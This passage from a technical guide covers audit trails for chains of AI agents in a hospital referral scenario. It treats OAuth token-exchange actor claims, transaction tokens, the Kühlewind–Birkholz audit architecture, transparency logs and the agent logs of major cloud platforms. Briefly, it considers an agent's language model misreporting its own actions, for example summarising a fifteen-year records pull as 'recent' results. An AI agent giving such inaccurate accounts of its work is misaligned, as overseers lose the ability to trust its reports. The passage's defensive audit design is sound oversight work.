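The may_act claim is harder to use after the first hop. To control who may take over from referral-agent, the server would have to name records-agent in a new may_act claim in the token it issues at 09:55, but referral-agent may not have chosen a helper by then. Naming one helper too early will block legitimate work if the agent picks another, and allowing every plausible helper restricts very little. The claim works well for a fixed sequence of programs, but when agents choose their helpers at run time, the server needs to decide at each exchange who may take over.

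An auditor will not find may_act in the final token. In the standard's example, the subject token contains may_act, and the issued token contains act but not may_act. Evidence that the server enforced may_act has to come from the server's configuration and logs.

### How a hop disappears

Suppose that records-agent's developer leaves out the actor token, so that the exchange can only produce impersonation. Jones and colleagues do not specify what should happen to an act claim that is already in the subject token. One server might copy it unchanged, and another might drop it. Lab-agent then makes its own exchange correctly, and lab-system receives one of these:

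```
# the server copied the old act claim
"act": { "sub": "lab-agent", "act": { "sub": "referral-agent" } }

# the server dropped the old act claim
"act": { "sub": "lab-agent" }
```

Records-agent is missing from both. The second looks short to anyone who knows how referrals work, but the first is more deceptive because it shows a plausible direct handover from referral-agent to lab-agent that never happened. Both signatures are valid, and no agent has attacked anything.

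In the draft proposal *Cryptographically Verifiable Actor Chains for OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange*, Prasad, Krishnan and colleagues (2026) note that the standard permits nested actors but sets no common rules for preserving, extending, disclosing or validating a path over successive exchanges. As a result, two products can both follow the standard and produce different chains from the same events.

The missing hop may still be recoverable. If the server authenticated the software that made the request, its log can show that records-agent was the client, and some tokens carry the client's identity in a client_id claim. But *OAuth Actor Profile for Delegation* (McGuinness, 2026) cautions against treating the client as the actor, since several agents can share one client registration. If the hospital's agent platform has a single registration, the log will show the platform's name for all three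 agents.

A short chain can also be deliberate, since the standard advises organisations to put only the minimum necessary data in tokens. An auditor should therefore ask whether hops were left out on purpose and where the full chain is recorded.

### The "informational only" rule

Under the standard's "informational only" rule, lab-system considers dr-rao, lab-agent, the scope and the other top-level fields, but not records-agent or referral-agent, when deciding whether to release the blood results.

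The rule makes sense because the server examines lab-agent's credential just before issuing lab-agent's token, but does not examine referral-agent's. It copies referral-agent's name from the token it received. McGuinness likewise notes in his proposal that an issuer has not independently authenticated earlier actors merely because they appear in a token it reissues.

The rule divides the things a hospital might want lab-system to do with a chain as follows.

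| What lab-system does | Within the rule? |
|---|---|
| Writes all four names to its log | Yes |
| Refuses the request because lab-agent is not on its approved list | Yes, lab-agent is the current actor |
| Releases the results and alerts the privacy officer to an unusual chain | Yes |
| Refuses because a billing agent appears among the earlier actors | No |
| Refuses because the chain contains more than two agents | No |
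| Withholds the results until someone approves, because the chain scored badly | No, withholding is an access decision |

This rule can be awkward in an emergency. Suppose the hospital learns that an attacker has taken over records-agent. The rule prohibits the obvious response, which is to make lab-system refuse every token with records-agent anywhere in its chain. The hospital can instead disable records-agent's credentials at the authorization server, so that it gets no new tokens. But tokens already issued to lab-agent because of records-agent's earlier requests will still work until they expire. The hospital might reasonably break the rule for those few minutes and write down why.

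Top-level claims may affect access, so the authorization server could examine the chain itself and add a top-level claim with its conclusion, such as the number of hops. This would stay within the letter of the rule, because lab-system would rely on a statement the server had made for that purpose. McGuinness recommends top-level claims for information about the chain as a whole. Liu and colleagues also propose a top-level claim, delegation_chain, with signed entries for each hop.

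One view is that organisations that rely on the nested names anyway are misusing the standard. The standard explicitly prohibits this in the same part of the text that introduces nesting, so they cannot blame the format when a chain turns out to be false. The opposing view is that people will rely on whatever data a system logs, especially when it arrives inside a signed token and looks like a complete history. A compliance officer who sees four names in a report will not have seen the prohibition in the standard.

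Recent drafts by specialists support the opposing view. Liu and colleagues write that nested claims let services "trace the actor lineage for authorization decisions", a use the rule forbids. *OAuth Identity and Authorization Chaining Across Domains* (Schwenkschuster, Kasselman and colleagues, 2026) describes systems whose authorization policy takes intermediary services into account. That is hard to reconcile with the rule unless the intermediaries appear in a top-level claim. McGuinness treats earlier actors as context but allows a deployment to apply its own policy to them. We can hardly expect hospital administrators to be stricter about earlier actors than the people drafting OAuth extensions.

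Basing access decisions on the earlier actors named in a token is a misuse. Auditors have no assurance that those names are right, so it makes sense for them to treat the names as leads. If the token shows records-agent as an earlier actor, the auditor can look for records-agent's exchange in the authorization server's log and cite that entry as the evidence.

### Naming the first agent and labelling the others

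Several IETF drafts build on token exchange or fill gaps around it. Anyone can submit a draft, and each version expires within six months, so a draft's current status is worth checking when a vendor claims to support it.

*OAuth 2.0 Extension* (Dissanayaka and Senarath, 2025) addressed the first hop, from a person to an agent. It proposed adding a requested_actor parameter to the request for the user's authorization, to identify the specific agent that would act. Dr-rao's approval could then be for referral-agent and not just for the platform that hosts it. The proposal would not have changed the handovers at 09:56 and 09:57. No IETF working group adopted it, and it expired on 26 February 2026. A product that still advertises it is following an abandoned proposal, though naming the agent when the user gives permission is still a good idea.

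McGuinness concentrates on what goes inside act. In his profile, lab-agent's entry would look like this:

```
"act": {
  "iss": "hospital-auth",
  "sub": "lab-agent",
  "sub_profile": "ai_agent",
  "act": { ... }
}
```

The iss field is required and identifies the naming system that "lab-agent" belongs to. Two organisations may each have a lab-agent, and only the name and iss together distinguish them. The sub_profile field is a recommended label for the kind of party, and it can hold more than one value, such as "service ai_agent". If the label is absent, a service must not guess what the actor is. A service that treats kinds of actor differently should then apply its stricter policy for unknown parties.

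The issuer can also put a sub_profile at the top level to classify the principal. This would help an auditor tell whether a chain started with a person or a service account, which a bare identifier like svc-clinical only suggests. The field does not show that the person approved anything. The profile leaves each organisation to decide which agents may act for which people. The profile is an individual proposal, posted in April 2026, and the first version was valid until 1 November.

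### One token for the whole task

Tulshibagwale, Fletcher and Kasselman (2026), in *Transaction Tokens*, take a different approach for systems inside one organisation. A single service issues a short-lived token at the start of a task, and every program involved must pass it on unmodified. In the hospital it might contain:

```
{
  "aud": "hospital",
  "txn": "ref-20931",
  "sub": "dr-rao",
  "scope": "referral.prepare",
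  "req_wl": "referral-agent"
}
```

The txn claim is a unique identifier for the task, and req_wl is the program that requested the token. The draft defines no claim that lists the actors, so lab-system would receive a token that identifies neither records-agent nor lab-agent. An auditor has to reconstruct the chain from the logs. If every agent records ref-20931 alongside its own name and the time, the auditor can search for that value and find each hop. Any agent that does not log it will be missing from the reconstructed chain.

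For an investigation, I would be wrong to call this weaker than nested act claims.

The shared identifier also makes it possible to find the actions each agent took along the way, which a list of names does not show. A hospital can use both by putting an act claim in the tokens and a shared identifier in the logs.

A program that starts work on a timer may ask for a transaction token on behalf of a user it has chosen itself, and the draft lets it identify that user, the token's principal, in an unsigned object. The issuing service must authenticate the program and check that it may make the request, but dr-rao need not be present. A token from a follow-up job at 02:00 could therefore look much like one from the 09:55 request.

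By August 2026 the IETF's OAuth working group had reached consensus on the draft and planned to submit it in December to the steering group that approves standards. *Transaction Tokens For Agents* (Raut, 2026), an individual proposal, applies the same tokens to agents without defining new token types. An April 2026 version adds an actor field for the agent performing the action and a principal field for whoever initiated it. The principal may be absent when an agent works independently, so a missing principal is not necessarily an error.

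### Crossing into another organisation

If lab-system belongs to an outside laboratory, it may not accept a token from the hospital's server. Schwenkschuster and colleagues standardise a two-step route. Lab-agent first uses token exchange to get a signed grant from the hospital's authorization server, addressed to the laboratory's server. It then presents the grant to the laboratory's server, which checks the signature against the hospital's public key and issues its own access token for lab-system. The two organisations must have agreed beforehand to trust each other's servers.

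Either server may add, change or remove claims as the request crosses the boundary. Sometimes this is necessary, because the laboratory may know dr-rao by another identifier, and sometimes it protects privacy. The laboratory's server must refuse the request if it cannot identify the subject, but the draft does not define how the transferred claims should look, and it does not require the list of agents to survive. Lab-system could quite properly receive this:

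```
{
  "iss": "laboratory-auth",
  "aud": "lab-system",
  "sub": "hospital-user-8812",
  "scope": "labs"
}
```

*OAuth Identity and Authorization Chaining Across Domains* is the most advanced of these drafts. In August 2026 it was in the RFC Editor's queue, the last stage before publication. Its review history lists implementations from Keycloak, Okta, Auth0 and others, so hospitals may already be using it with their suppliers.

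An auditor at the laboratory would see one unfamiliar identifier and no agents. To connect hospital-user-8812 with dr-rao and the three agents in between, the auditor needs the log of whichever server made the substitution and the hospital's record of the exchange that produced the grant. A contract with the laboratory should settle who keeps each record and for how long.

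## Recording approvals, actions and permission changes outside the token

A contract that only required the hospital and the laboratory to keep their tokens would not give an auditor a record of what the agents did. If the hospital saved the token that lab-agent used at 09:58 and the public key needed to check its signature, the auditor would learn that the authorization server let lab-agent read lab results on dr-rao's behalf for a few minutes. The token would not show how many times lab-agent used that permission, if at all, or that it fetched fifteen years of results.

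The approval at 10:02 is missing altogether. If the authorization server then issued a token letting referral-agent send the letter, the token would look the same whether dr-rao had pressed a button or a policy had granted the permission automatically. Saving tokens in the log is also a security risk, because anyone who can read the log can usually use them until they expire.

An audit trail therefore needs separate records, which the systems involved write as events happen. *An Architecture for Auditing Agent Delegation and Interactions* (Kühlewind and Birkholz, 2026) proposes a structure for them. In its example, a traveller asks an agent for a cheap flight, the request passes through a booking agency's agent and an airline's, and the traveller gets a non-cancellable business-class ticket. Without records linking the request, the handovers and the purchase, the traveller cannot tell which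 of the three agents went wrong or whom to ask for a refund.

The proposal is an individual IETF draft, and version 01 is dated 7 September 2026. Its field names are placeholders, so no product can comply with it yet, but a hospital can still divide up its records the way the draft does.

### Four types of record

Kühlewind and Birkholz observe that an auditor has to be able to connect an agent's dealings with people, through prompts and approvals, to its dealings with other systems, through calls and handovers. They also note that an agent's permissions change while it works, so a single statement of them is not enough. They therefore propose four types of record.

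| Type | What it captures | In the referral |
|---|---|---|
| Interaction | Prompts, model responses, instructions, approvals and refusals, and conversations between agents | dr-rao's request at 09:55 and approval at 10:02 |
| Action | A call to a tool or service, at the point where it took effect | The read at 09:58 |
| Delegation | Who gave authority to whom, with its scope and limits | The handovers at 09:56 and 09:57 |
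| Authorization transition | A change in what a party may do, such as a grant, an extra permission, a revocation or an expiry | Referral-agent gaining permission to send the letter |

Delegation records and authorization transition records overlap, since a handover usually changes what the receiving agent may do. But permissions can also change without a handover. If the hospital cancels lab-agent's access, for example, only a transition record would show the change.

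Each party records its own behaviour, so an auditor does not have to trust a single observer. The application where dr-rao types and gives approvals writes the interaction records, the agents write the delegation records, and lab-system writes a record of each request it handles. The draft assigns action records to the agent in one passage and to the boundary where the action took effect in another. For the 09:58 read, that boundary is lab-system. A hospital should collect both versions, because the differences between them are informative. The draft does not say who writes transition records, but the authorization server is the obvious choice, since it grants and narrows the permissions.

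### Linking the records

Every record from one piece of work carries the same trace identifier, which serves the same purpose as the txn claim in a transaction token. A record can also carry a parent identifier, which identifies the event that led to it. With both, an auditor can start at the 09:58 read and work back to dr-rao's request.

No central system maintains these links, so each party has to copy the identifiers into its own records and pass them on. If an agent drops them, lab-system is left with an entry that can't be matched to a known task. Kühlewind and Birkholz suggest carrying the identifiers either in a claim inside the access token or in HTTP headers, which are labelled fields sent with a web request. The authorization server's signature protects a claim in the token, but a plain header contains whatever the sending agent put there.

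Headers work where tokens do not. An old laboratory system may accept only an API key, a fixed password for programs, which has no room for extra claims. Sweeney (2026), replying to the proposal on an IETF mailing list, asked for guidance on chains in which some hops use cookies, API keys or custom session tokens. Version 01 of the proposal contains none.

The sample token in the draft also lists the parties so far in a field called delegation_chain. The list starts with the user, which makes it easier to read than nested act claims. The act claim remains the cryptographic record of the chain, and the draft leaves how to reconcile the two, if they differ, for later work. Developers should not copy the sample token as it stands, because it puts the agent's name in the sub field, which the accompanying text reserves for the person on whose behalf the agent acts.

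### Replaying the referral

The hospital's records from that morning might look like this, all with the trace identifier ref-20931. The times now include seconds. The referral app is the program dr-rao uses to talk to referral-agent.

| ID | Time | Type | Parent | Written by | Content |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| int-1 | 09:55:00 | Interaction | none | referral app | dr-rao asks for a referral for patient 4471 |
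| auth-1 | 09:55:01 | Transition | int-1 | authorization server | referral-agent: from nothing to history, labs |
| del-1 | 09:56:00 | Delegation | int-1 | referral-agent | To records-agent: history, labs |
| auth-2 | 09:56:01 | Transition | del-1 | authorization server | records-agent: from nothing to history, labs |
| del-2 | 09:57:00 | Delegation | del-1 | records-agent | To lab-agent: labs, until 10:00 |
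| auth-3 | 09:57:01 | Transition | del-2 | authorization server | lab-agent: from nothing to labs |
| act-1 | 09:58:00 | Action | del-2 | lab-system | lab-agent reads blood results of patient 4471 |
| auth-4 | 10:00:00 | Transition | auth-3 | authorization server | lab-agent: from labs to nothing, on expiry |
| int-2 | 10:02:10 | Interaction | int-1 | referral app | dr-rao approves sending the letter |
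| auth-5 | 10:02:11 | Transition | int-2 | authorization server | referral-agent: from history, labs to history, labs, letter.send |
| act-2 | 10:02:15 | Action | int-2 | mail-system | referral-agent sends the letter |

Written out in the draft's format, with the date omitted, auth-5 would be:

```
{
  "event_id": "auth-5",
  "trace_id": "ref-20931",
  "parent_id": "int-2",
  "timestamp": "10:02:11",
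  "type": "authorization_transition",
  "holder": "referral-agent",
  "previous_state": { "scope": ["history", "labs"] },
  "new_state": { "scope": ["history", "labs", "letter.send"] },
  "trigger": { "type": "user_approval" },
  "actor": { "type": "user", "id": "dr-rao" }
}
```

The holder field is an addition to the draft's sample, which identifies the person who caused the change but not the party whose permissions changed. A reader can guess that party when there is only one agent, but the records would be ambiguous with three agents in one trace.

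To find out what was permitted at a given moment, an auditor assumes that every agent starts with no permissions and applies the transition records in chronological order up to that moment.

| Moment | referral-agent | records-agent | lab-agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 09:58:00, the read | history, labs | history, labs | labs |
| 10:02:00, before the approval | history, labs | history, labs | nothing |
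| 10:02:15, the letter | history, labs, letter.send | history, labs | nothing |

At 10:02:00 no agent could send the letter. Referral-agent gained that permission at 10:02:11, just after dr-rao's approval, and used it at 10:02:15. If the log recorded only hours and minutes, the approval, the new permission and the sending would all be stamped 10:02, and the auditor could tell their order only from the parent links. The replay also shows that records-agent could still read the patient's history at 10:02, although its part of the work was over.

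Each transition record repeats the previous permissions so an auditor can spot gaps. If auth-5 had listed "history" as the only previous permission, either a record of the hospital withdrawing "labs" would be missing or one of the existing records would be wrong.

The same method finds two faults in the draft's own samples, which share one trace identifier. An agent creates a calendar event at 10:00, but the approval that adds permission to write to the calendar comes at 10:02. At 10:01 the agent gives a sub-agent permission to send email, although according to the 10:02 record the agent had only permission to read the calendar before the approval. The samples exist to illustrate the fields, so the times are probably careless mistakes. In a real audit trail, both faults would be findings, and an auditor could not detect the early calendar write from the action record alone, because it lists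 the write permission as already in force.

Missing expiry records and mismatched clocks can spoil a replay. Nothing happens inside a system when a token expires, so auth-4 will exist only if the hospital has set its server to record expiries. Otherwise the auditor has to work out each expiry from the time limits in earlier records. The times come from different machines, so if mail-system's clock ran ten seconds slow, the letter would appear to have gone out before dr-rao approved it.

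### Why the recorder should be separate from the agent

Lab-agent's own account of the read could be wrong because an attacker controls the agent, or because its language model wrote a poor summary, such as "checked recent blood results" after fetching fifteen years of them. Kühlewind and Birkholz therefore treat the agent as untrusted. They think an agent's records of itself can be useful operating data but are not, on their own, evidence that a third party should accept as undeniable. They want a logically separate auditing service to collect the records, put them in a standard form and sign them with its own key.

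They do allow some compromises. The process that hosts an agent may also act as its recorder. This is easier to set up but lets the agent and recorder collude, so the hospital would need to register the records with an outside log. Alternatively, each agent can run its own store and send its records to the store of the agent it is dealing with. Records-agent and lab-agent would then each hold a copy of the other's records, and neither could change its record of the 09:57 handover unnoticed. This helps when different companies run the two agents, but it does little on the hospital's platform, where one operator controls both stores.

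The recorder needs to be separate from anyone the auditor has reason to distrust. A recorder on another machine, run by administrators who have no control over the agents, protects the hospital against a hijacked agent. But a patient's lawyer who suspects the hospital of rewriting the trail will want a copy held by someone outside the hospital.

Lab-system's record is the best evidence of the read itself. Lab-system checks the token and releases the data, so it can log the request as it arrived, regardless of what lab-agent reports. Comparing that log with lab-agent's report is more useful than reading either alone.

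| What the auditor finds | Possible explanations |
|---|---|
| Only lab-system recorded the read | Lab-agent omitted it or lost its log, or someone else used lab-agent's token |
| Only lab-agent recorded the read | The request failed, lab-agent described a read that never happened, or lab-system's log is incomplete |
| Both recorded it, but lab-system shows far more results | Lab-agent's summary was inaccurate, and lab-system's figure is the one to rely on |

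Some parts of lab-system's record are still second-hand. Lab-system observes which token arrived, which patient the request concerned and how many results it returned, but it copies the trace identifier, the parent link and the list of earlier parties from what lab-agent sent. An auditor should give much more weight to what lab-system observed than to what it copied.

### Attestation and transparency logs

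Even with a separate recorder, an auditor may wonder whether someone has forged or edited the file. Kühlewind and Birkholz offer two protections, attestation and transparency logs, which a hospital can use separately or together.

Attestation helps an auditor judge whether a record is authentic. In its weakest form, a program signs its own record, which shows only that the holder of a particular key produced it. In remote attestation, a machine supplies evidence about the software it is running and how that software is configured, and a separate verifier evaluates the evidence. This gives the auditor some reason to believe that the approved version of lab-agent, not a modified copy, was running at 09:58. The draft takes its method from RATS, a 2023 IETF architecture for remote attestation. If evidence is unavailable, the recorder can note that for the auditor.

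A transparency log is an append-only log that accepts a signed record and returns a receipt. From then on, nobody can credibly deny that the record existed with that content, and the log's operator cannot show different histories to different auditors. The draft uses SCITT, an IETF design for tracking digital supply chains, for this purpose. Birkholz is an author of both RATS and SCITT, so the draft naturally builds on them, but a hospital could get similar protection from other products.

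| Problem with the 09:58 record | Attestation | Transparency log |
|---|---|---|
| Someone without the signing key edits it | Detects the edit, because the signature no longer matches | Detects the edit if the recorder had already registered the record |
| The recorder's administrator rewrites and re-signs it a month later | Usually does not help | Detects the change |
| Someone deletes it | Does not help | Keeps an entry that no longer has a matching record |
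| A modified copy of lab-agent wrote it | Remote attestation can detect this | Does not help |
| The approved lab-agent described the read wrongly | Does not help | Does not help |
| No system recorded the read | Does not help | Does not help |

A log protects a record only once the record is registered. Kühlewind and Birkholz want the auditing service to register important records before they leave the environment where the work took place, or as soon as the network permits. If the hospital instead sends them in a batch each night, an insider has all day to change the 09:58 entry, and the receipt will then cover the changed version. Auditors should compare the time on each receipt with the time of the event. Kühlewind and Birkholz also warn against relying on a single verifier or log if the hospital wants protection against one of them being compromised. In that case, it should register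 records with several logs and check that they agree.

### The privacy cost

Interaction records are the most informative for an auditor and also the most sensitive. Dr-rao's request at 09:55 may contain the patient's name, symptoms and suspected diagnosis, and the records may also hold the model's reasoning and the data it fetched. A hospital that stores all this copies part of the patient's chart into a system whose administrators may have had no reason to see the chart. If the hospital registers the full text with an outside transparency log, even more people may be able to read it.

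As a remedy, Kühlewind and Birkholz propose registering only a hash, a short fingerprint computed from the content, while the hospital keeps the content under its own control. An auditor obtains the text from the hospital, computes its hash and compares the result with the log. Any change to the text would produce a different hash. They recommend the same for tool output, so act-1 would contain a hash of the blood results instead of the results themselves. If a record has to include the content, the format should allow the recorder to encrypt it for a particular auditor.

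Someone who knows the format of a short log entry could still identify the patient by computing the entry's hash for every possible patient number until one matches. Adding a random value to the content before hashing prevents this, provided that the hospital stores the value with the content. As the draft points out, registration also reveals that an interaction took place at a certain time, even if nobody can read the content. Once the hospital deletes the original text, the hash is of little use because an auditor can no longer check what the text was. Retention periods therefore have to cover the stored content as well as the log.

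The trace identifier creates a different problem, because it links activity across every service that receives it. If the hospital sends its identifiers to an outside laboratory, the laboratory can learn roughly how large the hospital's workflow is, how its steps fit together and which agents took part. Flanagan (2026), in *What Exactly Are We Identifying When We Identify an AI Agent?*, is particularly concerned about identifiers that would let services link one person's activities in different parts of their life. She imagines an agent booking a flight under instructions that reveal a medical condition and a job interview the traveller has kept from an employer. Hospitals will receive such identifiers themselves when patients send agents to request their records. An identifier that stays the same across a pharmacy, an insurer and a clinic would let those organisations piece together a patient's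 affairs.

Kühlewind and Birkholz suggest encrypting the identifiers so that only chosen auditors can read them, or using a different identifier for each service where nobody needs to correlate the records. A hospital could also replace the list of parties with an opaque code at its boundary and keep the key. All these measures make an outside auditor more dependent on the hospital, which may be slow to cooperate if the audit could show that its own agent was at fault.

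### What the architecture does not cover

The architecture is for use after the event. Systems may write the records in real time, but using them to block an agent mid-task is outside the draft's scope. Some organisations want to use chain data for anomaly detection and trust scoring, which would need a separate design.

Kühlewind and Birkholz also acknowledge that they have no solution for a service that refuses to record what happened at its boundary. If the outside laboratory refused, the hospital would have only lab-agent's account of the read, so the hospital's contract with the laboratory should require it to provide such records.

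The architecture also cannot deal with collusion among the operators of all the roles. A hospital that runs the agents, the authorization server, lab-system, the recorder and the log could fabricate a complete history of events that never happened, in which every parent link resolves and the replay works. Even a sparse record held by an independent party can therefore be worth more than a detailed trail from a single operator. The draft also does not address whether the language model behind an agent has the right aims. The records may help an auditor notice a badly behaved agent, but they will not correct its behavior.

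### The AUDIT session

Kühlewind and Birkholz announced the first version of their draft on 19 May 2026 and proposed a charter for an IETF working group. Kühlewind (2026), in *Agent Use of Delegation and Interaction Traceability (AUDIT)*, requested a "birds of a feather" session, an initial discussion of a topic, at the IETF's July meeting in Vienna to help form the group. Birkholz and Pam Dingle of Microsoft joined her as proponents. They argued that logs, tracing systems and authorization frameworks each capture part of what happens, but that no common method connects a user's intent, the delegation chain, the permissions and the resulting actions across organisations.

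The IETF declined the request on 6 July, and the request's history does not include a reason. A lack of interest in AI agents is unlikely to be why, since three of the five such sessions held in Vienna were about them (IETF, 2026).

AUDIT got its session at the following IETF meeting, in San Francisco in November. The 90-minute agenda excluded presentations of draft solutions. Kühlewind had ten minutes to explain the architecture, including the difference between logging and auditing. Three speakers then had five minutes each on use cases: individual users, companies that set up cloud services, and the auditing of audio and text. The longest block, half an hour, was for open discussion of the scope and charter, followed by questions from the chairs and next steps.

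This kind of session does not create a working group, which needs a charter approved by the IETF's steering group. Under the charter proposed in May, the group would write an architecture, data models, extensions to existing protocols and deployment advice. The charter expressly excludes auditing policies and compliance frameworks. A successful working group would therefore give the hospital a common format for recording dr-rao's approval at 10:02, but the hospital would still have to decide whether the 09:58 read should have needed approval too.

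## Finding out what an agent platform really logs

Until a common format exists, the hospital's audit trail consists of whatever its commercial platforms log. Those platforms differ in whether they record the person, the agent or both, and a hospital cannot learn from a survey which kind it has bought. The Cloud Security Alliance survey relied on professionals judging their own systems. An independent measurement would need outsiders to inspect the logs at a sample of organisations. A single hospital can get a better answer by running a known task and reading every log entry the task produces.

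### Running the referral on a test account

Matt Graeber of the security company Red Canary recommends this approach for Microsoft's platform. Graeber, in *Investigating suspicious AI workflows in Microsoft Entra Agent ID*, advises replicating each way an agent can sign in and observing how the logs differ. For the referral, the procedure could be:

1. Turn on the logs that are off by default. AWS, Amazon's cloud business, does not record calls through its agent gateway until the customer enables "data events", which cost extra, according to AWS's *Amazon Bedrock AgentCore Gateway event types*. Customers of Google Cloud must likewise switch on the logs of model use, as Google Cloud's *Enable Data Access audit logs* explains.
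2. Create two test physicians, test-a and test-b, with the same permissions as dr-rao, and a fictional patient.
3. Run the whole referral as test-a, from the request to the letter, and write down the time of each step to the second. Then repeat it as test-b.
4. If the platform can run agents on a schedule, run the task once more with no physician signed in.
5. Export the raw entries from every system that took part, because a dashboard may hide fields.

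The second physician makes the results much easier to interpret. If an entry differs between test-a and test-b only in its time and serial numbers, it does not identify the person. An opaque code that differs between the two is enough if the hospital keeps the list linking codes to people.

The hospital might end up with a table like this one, which is fictional:

| Log | Person | Agent that acted | Agents before it |
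|---|---|---|---|
| Authorization server, last exchange | test-a | lab-agent | records-agent, referral-agent |
| lab-system | missing | svc-clinical | missing |
| mail-system | test-a | missing | missing |

Here the authorization server records the whole chain, lab-system logs only a shared account, and mail-system logs the letter as though the physician had sent it in person. The hospital can trace the request for the blood results only by matching lab-system's entry to the authorization server's. It should check before an audit whether the two entries share an identifier for matching them.

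### Microsoft: one email in three logs

Entra Agent ID gives agents their own identities in Entra, Microsoft's identity service. In May 2026 Graeber had an agent called Agent001 send an email on his behalf with the subject "Here is your invoice", then investigated it as if it were suspicious.

| Log | Person | Agent | What it added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purview, Microsoft's compliance log | Sign-in name | ID number | Recipient and subject of the email |
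| Microsoft Graph activity, which records requests to Microsoft's programming interface | ID number | ID number | The request itself and the sender's real network address |
| Entra sign-in log | Name | ID number and name | The permissions in the agent's token |

All three entries identify both parties, but Graeber had to match them using the token and request identifiers. Timestamps would have been a poor guide, because the first two logs record the token's issue at 15:21:45 and the third records the sign-in at 15:26:45. The network address in the Purview entry belonged to Microsoft, so it did not show where the request came from.

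Graeber inferred that Agent001 was acting for someone from two values in the sign-in entry, because no field records this directly. One value marks the application as an agent, and the other marks the subject as "notAgentic". Agents can also have their own user accounts, and sign-ins from those accounts appear in the same log. Only the second value distinguishes them from sign-ins on behalf of a person.

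Each entry contains one agent. The Purview entry also includes the identifier of the agent's blueprint (the template from which an administrator creates agents), which a reader could mistake for another hop. None of the three entries has a field for an earlier agent, so they could not have shown it if referral-agent had asked Agent001 to send the email.

The entry for Graeber's consent also records a broader permission than one person allowing one agent to act for him. It shows that he let the blueprint's agents act for users, but it does not mention Agent001, and Microsoft says several agents can share one blueprint. The entry gives the consent type as "AllPrincipals", Microsoft's term for a grant that covers every user in the organisation.

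Two details of Microsoft's logs can spoil a test. The audit log files agent events under older categories, so the creation of an agent appears as "Add service principal", and only the agentType field shows that it concerns an agent. A script that exports the log through Microsoft Graph must send a particular header to receive two of the possible agentType values, including the one for an agent's own user account. Microsoft's *Extend Sign-In Log Monitoring to Cover Agent Identity Traffic* warns that existing alert rules do not recognise the new values until someone updates them.

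### AWS: an anonymous caller

Bedrock AgentCore is AWS's service for running agents, and its gateway passes their calls to tools. CloudTrail, AWS's audit log, can record those calls. In the sample entry for a successful call in AWS's *Understanding Amazon Bedrock AgentCore Gateway CloudTrail events*, the field that normally identifies the caller contains the word "anonymous". If lab-agent read the blood results through such a gateway, the relevant parts of the entry might be:

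```
userIdentity.accountId    anonymous
eventTime                 09:58:00
params.name               lab-system___ReadResults
params.arguments          REDACTED
jwt.claims.sub            4ammg...
downstreamRequestIds      H3RDH...
```

The caller is anonymous because the gateway accepts JWTs instead of AWS's own credentials. AWS logs some of the token's claims, including sub, and recommends that customers use a meaningless code for sub instead of an email address. That protects privacy, but an auditor then needs the hospital's list of codes to identify the caller. If lab-agent signed in as itself, the sub claim identifies the software rather than a person.

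The redacted arguments matter just as much, because without them this entry would not show which patient's results lab-agent requested, or whether it asked for one year of results or fifteen. The last field holds the identifiers of the requests the gateway made in turn, so the auditor may be able to find the matching entry in lab-system's own log.

Since April 2026, an agent on AgentCore has been able to exchange a user's token for one that, according to AWS's *Amazon Bedrock AgentCore Identity now supports On-Behalf-Of (OBO) token exchange* (2026), carries the identities of both the user and the agent. The CloudTrail sample predates this feature and contains no act claim, so the test has to establish whether the log now records the agent's identity.

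What gets logged also depends on configuration. AWS's *Propagate user authorization context in AI agents with Amazon Bedrock AgentCore* describes an agent that looks up customer records in Salesforce for sales and finance staff. The token exchange settings include "Actor token: None", so the result is impersonation. Salesforce would enforce the employee's permissions correctly, which is the purpose of the example, but its log would probably show only the employee.

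### Okta: which product the hospital uses

Okta sells identity services, and its products for agents produce different records. Cross App Access uses a signed grant followed by an access token, as does a request that crosses into another organisation. Grasso's *Okta for AI Agents* reproduces the log entry that Okta wrote for one such grant in April 2026. The entry shows that an agent called Pricing Agent received permission to read pricing margins, and it identifies Grasso as the user.

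The entry lists the agent as the "actor" and the user, dr-rao, among the "targets", alongside the tokens. Searching the actor field for dr-rao would therefore miss every grant that an agent obtained for dr-rao. The entry also covers only the grant, which lasted five minutes. The pricing service's log would have to show what the agent did with it.

Grasso writes that the token's unique identifier becomes the transaction number in Okta's log, which lets an organisation match Okta's entries to those in its other systems. In his sample, the transaction number is the same as the request number, and the grant has a different identifier. A hospital should check which of these identifiers lab-system receives before relying on the match.

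Okta released agent-to-agent connections, which cover chains of agents, for general use in July 2026 (Okta, 2026). According to Okta's *Agent-to-agent connections*, the token records which agent started the request, which agents it went to, and in what order. Okta's *The identity blind spot in multi-agent workflows* adds that the audit log keeps the chain for every call long after the token expires, and promises "no correlation work". That would be the most complete record of the four platforms. But the announcement illustrates the log with a plain-English sentence instead of a real entry, so a buyer should ask to see an actual entry that includes at least two agents.

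Okta's ordinary token exchange, by contrast, carries the user's identity forward but emits no act claim, according to TrueFoundry, which sells a competing product for governing agents. A hospital that tells an auditor it uses Okta token exchange therefore hasn't established whether its logs contain a delegation chain.

### Google Cloud: room for several hops

Google Cloud can give each agent its own identity. According to its *Use Agent Identity with Agent Runtime*, logs show both the user's and the agent's identities when the agent acts on a user's behalf, and only the agent's when it acts on its own authority.

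Google Cloud's general format for audit entries, *AuditLog*, could record several hops. One field lists, in their original order, the parties that obtained a service account's credentials from one another. Another records the original user and the Google services that took part in a chain of calls. However, Google built these fields for service accounts and its own services, and the documentation does not say that one agent's call to another fills them. A third field, callerAgent, is for "information set when the caller is an agent", but its definition contains no fields of its own.

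The table sets out what the documentation supports for each platform when an agent acts for a user.

| Platform | Person | Agent | More than one agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft Entra Agent ID and Purview | Yes | Yes | No, in the entries that Graeber collected |
| AWS AgentCore gateway in CloudTrail | As a code, if the token is the user's | Not in AWS's sample | Not in AWS's sample |
| Okta Cross App Access | Yes, as a target | Yes, as the actor | No, in Grasso's sample |
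| Okta agent-to-agent connections | Yes, according to Okta | Yes, according to Okta | Yes, according to Okta |
| Google Cloud Agent Identity | Yes | Yes | The format has room, but nothing documents its use for agents |

### Shared service accounts

Any of these platforms can still produce a log that doesn't show who acted if the target system accepts only a shared account. Grasso describes how this happens in Okta. An administrator stores one username and password, and Okta gives them to two agents after each proves its own identity. Both agents then log in to the data system as the same user, so that system cannot tell them apart. People and scripts often use the same account too, so an entry for svc-clinical does not even show that an agent was responsible.

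Okta's log should show which agent fetched the password and when. If only lab-agent had it at 09:58, the hospital can reasonably infer that lab-agent used it, though this is weaker evidence than a direct entry. If records-agent had fetched it as well, the times don't show which agent used it. Neither log identifies the physician, because the agents fetch the password without any user's token.

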